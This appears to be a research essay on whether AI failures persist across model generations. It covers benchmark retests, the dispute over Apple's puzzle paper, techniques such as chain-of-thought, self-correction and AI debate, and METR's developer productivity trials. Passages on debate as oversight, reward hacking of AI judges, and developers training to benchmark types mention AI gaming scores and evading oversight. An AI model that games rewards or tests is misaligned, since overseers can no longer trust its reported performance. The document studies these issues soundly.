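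ARC Prize now publishes results for both set-ups, so we can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new set-up. On the standard set-up, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Preserving the model's reasoning then raised it to 99.9%. The set-up mattered far more at Astra's low reasoning setting, where the same change raised the score from 17.5% to 98%. New models account for most of the progress since March, but someone who tested Astra only at low reasoning on the standard set-up would have seen a failure that a different set-up could fix.

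Better software doesn't fix every failure. When the foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold from Duke, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The payment team can find out in an afternoon which case it faces by checking whether its own scaffold discards what the agent learned earlier in the run.

A task can also become possible before it becomes affordable. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize had paid human testers about $13 per attempt. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% for $4,100, or about $75 a game, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

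### Revised tests and trained-for tests

The FrontierMath row combines scores from two versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The original version may have marked some correct answers as wrong, which would make the early models look worse than they were, but this cannot explain most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had deserved credit for all 19 faulty problems, which is very unlikely, it would have solved fewer than half of the problems.

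OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on these problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the model had memorised answers.

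A company can train for a type of test without seeing any of the questions. It can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code, where 3 means green, without the prompt mentioning that code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

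Fodor (2025) argues more generally in *Line Goes Up?* that developers optimise for benchmarks, so scores rise quickly while basic weaknesses remain, and a high score is poor evidence of broad competence. In one example, GPT-4 answered 65% of a set of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. The argument was strong for models of that period, but it fits the later results in mathematics less well because a model cannot memorise the solution to a previously unsolved problem.

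Fodor's point still applies to the payment fault. Several companies wanted a good ARC-AGI score and could build thousands of practice puzzles, but none of them has a reason to build practice versions of one firm's payment system. The team will therefore benefit only from whatever carries over from general programming practice.

### OpenAI's open mathematics problems

OpenAI has run something close to a long retest on open mathematics problems. In OpenAI's post on pretraining loss, Pachocki writes that staff posed these problems to the company's models for more than a year, and that they began getting important results once they upgraded to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. Solutions to questions that researchers had thought about for years then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

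About five years earlier, the company's researchers had celebrated a model that scored 55% on simple word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a success rate of 1–2%, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought then that AI might remain unable to solve even moderately difficult Erdős problems.

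By August, an internal version of Astra had solved ten major problems, including the existence of non-sofic groups (a central question in group theory) and three Erdős problems. All ten solutions together took about $2,000 of computation, according to the announcement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

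This is the strongest case for treating a failure as provisional, because the models had no answer to copy and people had failed to solve the problems for decades. But Pachocki does not list the problems or say how often earlier models tried each one, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate for each model. They also cannot tell how much of the change came from the base model and how much from later training, prompts or computing time.

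Some failures may have occurred because nobody had asked the available models to solve the problem. After OpenAI announced its ten results, people gave the problem of non-sofic groups to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which were already public, and both proved that such groups exist. This retest was easier than the original problem, because knowing that a solution is within reach justifies persisting, but the result did not strictly require a better model.

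Most of the problems also remained unsolved. The October model solved 9% of those it tried if each family counts as one solved problem, or 18% if each manuscript does. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. So even in the field with the most dramatic reversals, there is much better evidence that later models will overturn some failures than that they will overturn most of them.

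*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set up a cleaner test. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that had remained open until August 2026, based on their difficulty and interest. An AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other AIs solved none.

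The success rates of 1–2% in January and 3% in the autumn come from very different sets of problems, so the small rise doesn't mean that models barely improved. By the autumn, AI had already solved many of the easier problems, and Bloom picked the hardest of those left. A success rate on the problems still open can stay flat while models improve quickly. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder, because a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while formalising it. Since the list is now fixed, later models' scores on it will show how quickly AI starts to solve hard problems it previously failed, without either effect distorting the comparison.

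### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple reported what many readers took to be a permanent limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be steadily increased. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others were a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and a version of Blocksworld. An answer counted only if every move was right.

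On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond some level of difficulty. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that level, and giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disc puzzle a little under 80% of the time and the eight-disc one almost never. Small independent errors cannot explain such a steep drop. If every move is equally likely to go wrong, a model that completes 127 moves 80% of the time should complete 255 about 64% of the time.

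Critics found ordinary explanations for several of the results. When one of them reran the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing all the moves would take too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through it. For fifteen discs, no model in the study could write an answer long enough to contain all the moves. The river crossing had a worse flaw, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. The researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it.

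Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper devastating. He had argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well only to cases similar to their training data, and saw the collapse as another example. Many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which he acknowledged as a weakness in the argument. He replied that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that an AI worth the name should combine human flexibility with a machine's accuracy. Marcus also quotes a message from Mirzadeh, who added that the models had failed even when they were given the steps and only had to follow them.

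The objections about output length weaken Mirzadeh's point less than they weaken the paper's main result. A limit on output length also cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage the 31 moves of a five-disc tower but not a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. But the critics had a good answer to Marcus on reliability. The same models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, so they could have succeeded with a code interpreter even though they failed under the paper's conditions.

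Retests soon reproduced the failure on one puzzle but not the other. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) used only river crossings that have a solution, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when the researchers split the task into stages. Readers who commented on Marcus's article also got mixed results. One got a correct eight-disc solution from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another found that a model solved nine discs only outside busy hours.

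Meyerson and colleagues (2025) then completed a 20-disc tower, which takes over a million moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split the task into single moves and had several separate calls of the model vote on each one. This change of method worked without a newer model, since OpenAI had released their main model, GPT-4.1 mini, two months before Apple's paper appeared.

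The failures in the Apple paper therefore had three causes, which were not equally likely to go away: an impossible task, a limit on output length and a weakness at long manual work. The paper's broader conclusion looks weaker now, since successors to these reasoning models have solved open problems in mathematics. Marcus's practical warning holds up better. Success with four discs did not guarantee success with eight, and an agent that repairs small faults in a test system may still fail on the real one.

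### Errors that shrank more slowly

Reliability improves more slowly than the best result a model can achieve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that GPT-5 solved over 67% of competition problems at the difficulty just above the level that public models had mastered. Given four tries at each problem, it solved every one at least once. This is consistent with the 67% rate, since four independent tries would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The chance that all four succeed is only 20%. People benefit from the 99% figure only if they can check which answers are correct.

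Rerunning a model helps only up to a point, even for someone who can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, pooled many runs of several models. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of those had not been solved by any other run in the pool. A few months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main set of problems. For failures of this kind, a new model helped more than dozens of extra attempts with the old one.

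In late 2026, a single try still fell short of the best possible result. First Proof (2026) gives AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and expert reviewers grade the answers. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that runs on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round, which used different problems.

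Solutions with correct proofs did not always cite earlier work adequately. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They considered this a substantial improvement over earlier models, but the citations still lag well behind the mathematics.

Factual errors can become more common with a new release. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers 33% of the time on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures, twice as often as its predecessor o1. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a hallucination rate (the rate at which a model makes things up) of 4.2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the company changed this to 2% on the launch page and then back to 4.2%. The 33% and 4.2% figures should not be read as a trend, because error rates depend heavily on the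 questions and on whether the model can look things up. The later figure suggests that errors have become fairly rare on whatever OpenAI tested, but at that rate an agent that makes 50 independent factual claims has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Newer models can also be worse at finishing a job. Mowshowitz quotes the media and software company Every, whose staff found that GPT-6.2 Astra wrote worse than its predecessors and stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. The same model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

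Paid remote work requires all of these kinds of reliability at once. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. This is an early score, like those in the table's second column, and only reruns on the same projects can show how quickly it changes. There is reason to expect it to rise more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI, because one missing file or careless drawing can make a client reject an otherwise good project, and no program can check most of the work automatically.

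### Which failures get a second test

The table can't be used to estimate the share of failed tasks that later models can do, because its tasks are far from a random sample. Benchmark designers look for tasks that they believe are solvable but that current models fail. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first try. Selecting tasks this way excludes those that AI can already do, and also many that it would be unable to do for decades.

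Suppose the tasks a model fails today need anywhere from 0 to 20 more doublings of capability, spread evenly, and capability doubles every 129 days. After four doublings, which would take 17 months, models would succeed at a fifth of these tasks. But a benchmark made up only of tasks within four doublings of current ability would go from 0% to 100% in the same period.

Selective reporting adds a second bias. Tao, whose lecture Adamczewski and Bloom cite, observes that "successes are announced and failures are not." If later models overturned 10 of 100 failures, and people reported every reversal but only one in ten of the failures that persisted, readers would hear of 10 reversals and 9 lasting failures. They might conclude that more than half of all failures are temporary.

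Some tasks will always fail because they have no solution. No future model will solve Apple's impossible river crossings, for example. Epoch AI's separate set of open problems requires mathematical objects that a program can check, and its designers estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A team that keeps retrying an unsolvable problem learns nothing from each new failure.

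No benchmark designer screened the payment fault, but the agent's one success in twenty runs provides similar information if the repair was genuine. It shows that the agent can fix the fault with the logs and permissions it already has, and that the fault is near the edge of what current models can do. Without that success, the team would have much less reason to expect the fault to behave like the problems in the table.

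## Techniques that stronger models rescued, and those they did not

The payment team could also ask its agent to check its own repair, or have a second agent criticise the repair. If neither technique helps today, the techniques may be bad, or the model may be too weak to benefit from them. The table shows four techniques that failed early tests and later worked.

| Technique | Early test | Later test | What made the difference |
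|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps (school maths) | accuracy fell from 4.9% to 4.1% (PaLM, 8 billion parameters) | rose from 17.9% to 56.9% (PaLM, 540 billion) | a larger base model |
| Self-correction (competition maths) | accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | rose by about 4 points (same model, retrained) | training aimed at the skill |
| Agent loops (software tasks) | 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | better models, probably mostly through training |
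| AI debate (human judges) | no better than a single AI adviser (GPT-4) | 88% accuracy, against 78% with a single adviser (GPT-4 Turbo) | a changed technique and stronger debaters |

Simply waiting makes sense only if a better base model would fix the failure, because developers keep building better base models anyway. They train models in a particular skill only if they think it is worthwhile, and a change of technique depends on someone thinking of it.

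### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models eight worked examples before giving them new problems, and compared this with showing them examples that gave only the final answers. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

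The cleanest comparison is between three sizes of Google's PaLM, measured in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Writing out steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 20 points at 62 billion and by 39 points at 540 billion. The prompt was the same each time, so the technique started working because the base model was larger. Small models in the study wrote fluent but illogical steps.

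The researchers also checked whether the steps themselves mattered. LaMDA, an older Google model, scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the model benefited only when it could use the steps to reach the answer.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls a technique emergent if it has no effect or does harm until the model is large enough. It puts the threshold for chain-of-thought at about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters, but the threshold varies with the task. At 62 billion parameters, chain-of-thought already improved PaLM's results on GSM8K a lot, but it lowered accuracy on a set of algebra questions from 25.6% to 22.4%. At 540 billion, it raised accuracy on the algebra questions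 from 25.2% to 35.8%.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 used chains of thought well enough that the company decided to train models specifically for it, which led to today's reasoning models. A tester in 2022 who had tried the technique only on a small model did not need to wait for these models, because larger models that benefited from it already existed.

### Self-correction

An agent that checks its own repair is attempting self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested the hardest version of this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where a model reviews and revises its answer without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

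Earlier papers had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Another attempt often produced a better answer, but the model could not identify which answers needed revising.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) blames the earlier failures on prompts and settings. It argues that self-correction works if the prompt does not suggest that the answer is wrong and the temperature is zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. That explanation doesn't fit all of the earlier results. Huang and colleagues had tested Llama 2 at zero temperature with a prompt that said the answer could be right or wrong, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62% to 36.5% after it reviewed its answers twice.

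Training was more effective. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which made its answers worse when asked to revise them. On a set of competition maths problems, revising corrected 4.6% of its answers but made 15.8% wrong. The researchers first collected successful corrections and trained the model to imitate them. The best version gained only 1.8 points from revising. Models trained this way learned to fix an older model's mistakes instead of their own, or to leave their answers alone.

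The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts. In the first phase, they rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second phase, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus when the second answer improved on the first. Revising had previously lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, but after this training it raised the score by about 4.4. The base model stayed the same, so someone who had only waited for a larger one might have missed this solution.

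Later work also points to training. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that reasoning models sometimes question a step before any error is visible. Such doubts account for 22–35% of their self-corrections. Standard models hardly ever do this, even those that often answer correctly without any correction. But many of the reasoning models' doubts are about steps that were already correct.

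But reinforcement learning does not automatically produce the skill. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and examined over a million of their reasoning records. The models changed strategy partway through in about 6% of these records, did not do so more often as training went on, and were usually less accurate when they did. The models were small and the training runs short, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Telling a model to reconsider when it was uncertain still raised its score by 8.4 points on one maths test.

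By 2026, simply asking a model to revise its answer often worked. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games. Revising raised the average score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on puzzles where the model had to find true and false values that satisfy a formula, a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. Revising spoiled at most 2.1% of answers on these puzzles, but up to 13% on other questions.

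The tasks differ from those in the 2023 failure, so this is not a strict retest. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revising with asking several times and taking the most common answer, and that comparison can change the conclusion. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, the method scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

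For the payment team, the results suggest that asking an agent to review its own repair is most useful when it has something definite to check. A test that reproduces the fault would help more than an instruction to look again.

### Agent loops

AutoGPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user set a goal, the model chose a step, the program carried it out and reported the result, and the model chose the next step. AutoGPT attracted a lot of interest but often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. The coding agents of 2026, such as Claude Code, use the same basic loop with improved tools and work far better.

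METR's measurements suggest that the loop began to work mainly because the models improved. New software for running the agents changed time horizons by at most about a third, whereas the horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The improvement could have come from the base model or from later training. The horizon of o3 was about 34 times GPT-4's, but the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. Unless the base model had improved in ways that the loss doesn't measure, most of this gain came from training in reasoning and tool use, and agents became reliable in large part because companies worked on making them so.

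### AI debate with human judges

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

The first trials of debate found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave human judges 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story. Quotations from the story made the judges more accurate, but arguments for the two possible answers did not. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without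 them.

Better AI could not have rescued these two experiments, because people wrote all the arguments. A change in the design helped. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story. The judges relied on the debaters, who could show them verified quotations, and the judges could ask questions and keep the debate going. Judges were right 84% of the time with skilled human debaters, compared with 74% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

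A few months later, AI debaters succeeded on the same kind of questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The experiment introduced the newer model and the selection of arguments together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

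Khan and colleagues' comparison of debaters provides the stronger case for waiting. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. They became less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive, with no opponent who could expose a misleading argument.

The benefit of debate may come mostly from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were right on 56.7% of hard questions with one adviser, 62.0% with two separate advisers (one for each answer), and 65.7% with trained debaters.

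More recent trials have used real-world questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The benefit was clearest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

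This result is encouraging but fragile. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged the debates, so the final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points and is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. When several judges' answers were combined, weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose further, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

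Debate had mixed results with AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on five pairs of debater and judge models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

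Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the payment team can check both conditions before it adds a critic. It can also keep the exchange short, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from adding rebuttals after a single critique.

Debate is also useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that a critic makes it harder for a model to exploit mistakes by the AI judge that scores it.

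Better AI could still undermine debate if it became equally good at defending truth and falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that being right gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. The experiments tested persuasion in conversation, which is closer to having a single adviser than to a debate, but they are still a reason to retest debate with each new generation of models, even though it has worked so far.

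### Supports that newer models no longer need

A stronger model can also make a technique pointless. Wei and colleagues added a calculator to chain-of-thought prompting, so that a program did the arithmetic in each step. On another set of word problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with 20 billion parameters from 19.1% to 42.7%. It raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model only from 93.3% to 93.5%, because that model already made few arithmetic errors on these problems.

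Chain-of-thought prompting was unnecessary on easy problems. With it, GPT-3's score rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on problems with several steps, but fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems with one. So when a technique brings no gain, it may be beyond the model's ability, or the model may already do well without it.

The same seems to be happening to prompts that ask a model to check its work. On hard reasoning questions with open answers, Stav and colleagues found that revising removed about 18% of DeepSeek V3.1's errors but only 7% of Gemini 3 Pro's. They suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason.

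A few of these supports were never needed. An earlier paper reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task where a model writes text using a list of given words. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request and got 81.8% on the first try. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. A clearer request worked better than a procedure that called the model seven times, and showing this did not require a newer model.

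Some alternatives to debate may also become obsolete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI advisers work through their disagreement instead of arguing. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average when the AI judges were weakest, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% when the judges were stronger.

The payment team's next model may no longer need a prompt that spells out how to debug, but it will still need the logs.

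### Techniques and tasks that scale did not rescue

On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected 11 such tasks through a public contest. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10 is a good one, even if the person who took it lost. But in the examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so the model can learn to look only at the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² training operations.

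Larger models reversed many of these trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim, Tay and co-workers, 2022) tested models trained with five times as much computation as those in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered as models grew, and on one it simply improved. A medium-sized model may be capable enough to pick up the misleading pattern, while a larger one can ignore it. McKenzie and colleagues also describe tasks on which performance first improves with size and then declines, so a few good results don't guarantee that larger models will do well either.

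Inverse scaling has not disappeared. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat larger ones, by 28 points on average. That gap is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose the problems on which small models had done better. These problems make up only about 4–11% of each benchmark. As the title indicates, limits on answer length can change which models do better, so part of the failure may come from elicitation.

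Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has had a different kind of failure. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are small networks, to break a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. They hoped to use these features to detect things like harmful intent. The usual test, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compares a detector built on these features with simpler detectors. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple detectors recognised harmful requests better, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

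There is little reason to expect a stronger model to make sparse autoencoders work better, because the model is what researchers are using them to understand. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few extremely large values inside a model interfere with the analysis, which is a problem with the method itself. The paper also tests a modified autoencoder, which is the kind of change that might help. Using a larger model would not remove the problem and might make it harder.

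Asking models about themselves has not become more reliable with scale either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they tend to do with what they do. Self-reports from three frontier models predicted those models' behaviour about as well as six smaller models' self-reports predicted theirs, with a difference of 0.02 on the study's scale (interval −0.12 to 0.17). When frontier models saw the test questions, their predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that the predictions reflect how AI assistants behave in general and little that is specific to the model making them.

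OpenAI expects today's main methods of alignment auditing (checking whether a model behaves as its developers intend) to work less well as models improve.

### Signs that came before the rescue

The clearest early sign that stronger models would rescue a technique was a gain that grew with model size. Someone who tried chain-of-thought prompting only on the smallest PaLM model would have dropped it, but trying the next size up would have revealed the trend. Wei and colleagues warn that no one could have predicted the trend from small models' results alone.

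Results on easier tasks sometimes gave an early sign that a technique would work in stronger models. Writing out steps did not help the 8-billion-parameter PaLM with school maths, but it raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 75% on a test of whether sentences about sport were plausible. Even a small model could use the technique if each step was simple enough.

In other cases, a technique worked once researchers replaced its weakest part. Self-correction helped when researchers used the correct answer to decide whether the model should revise, so the model's weakness was in judging answers. Debate helped when people argued in place of the models, which had lacked the skill to argue well. Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. They expected more skilled AI debaters to make debate useful,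 and results with GPT-4 Turbo confirmed this within months.

The payment team can run a similar test. An engineer could pick out the relevant log entries, or tell the agent which of its repairs had failed, without giving any other help. If the agent then succeeds, the team knows which skill to look for in the next model.

All these signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Nobody has counted how many techniques showed them and failed anyway, so the signs can help researchers decide what to retest but not estimate how likely it is to work.

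Testing whether a technique helps larger models more is fairly cheap. The team could run a small and a large model from the same family, each with and without the technique. If the gain is larger for the large model, the technique is worth retesting at the next release. If neither model gains anything, their scores without the technique show whether they are too weak for it or no longer need it. At a 5% success rate, twenty runs are too few to detect a modest gain, so the team should start with easier faults from the same payment system.

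## Experiments and company records on real work

Most of the tests so far ended when a program or a grader marked an answer, but the payment team's work would continue after that. An engineer has to describe the fault to the agent, read its repair and redo whatever is wrong. Even if the agent often succeeds, the engineer may lose time overall. To measure the time gained or lost, researchers have to observe people doing real work, and few have repeated such a study as models improved.

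### METR's trials with open-source developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

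Code that passes its tests but still needs work may explain part of the slowdown. That August, METR (2025) reported that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on real software issues, wrote code that passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read a sample of 15 attempts and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. A developer has to spend time finishing such code, and a pass/fail score doesn't include that time.

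METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
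| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The ten returning developers are the closest thing to a retest. If they are typical of the original group, a task that would take them 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with the early 2025 tools and 82 with the later ones. The change is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But neither of the new estimates is clearly different from no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

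The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

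This selection makes the gains from AI look smaller. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 20%. If developers withhold from the trial half of the tasks on which AI helps, it will show an average saving of only 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot say by how much. Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI.

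Bowley objects to posts that present the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5–25% depending on the developer and the task. It used assumptions that favour high values in order to explore how much selection could matter. One combined estimate was 20%, compared with about 6% for METR's data as a whole.

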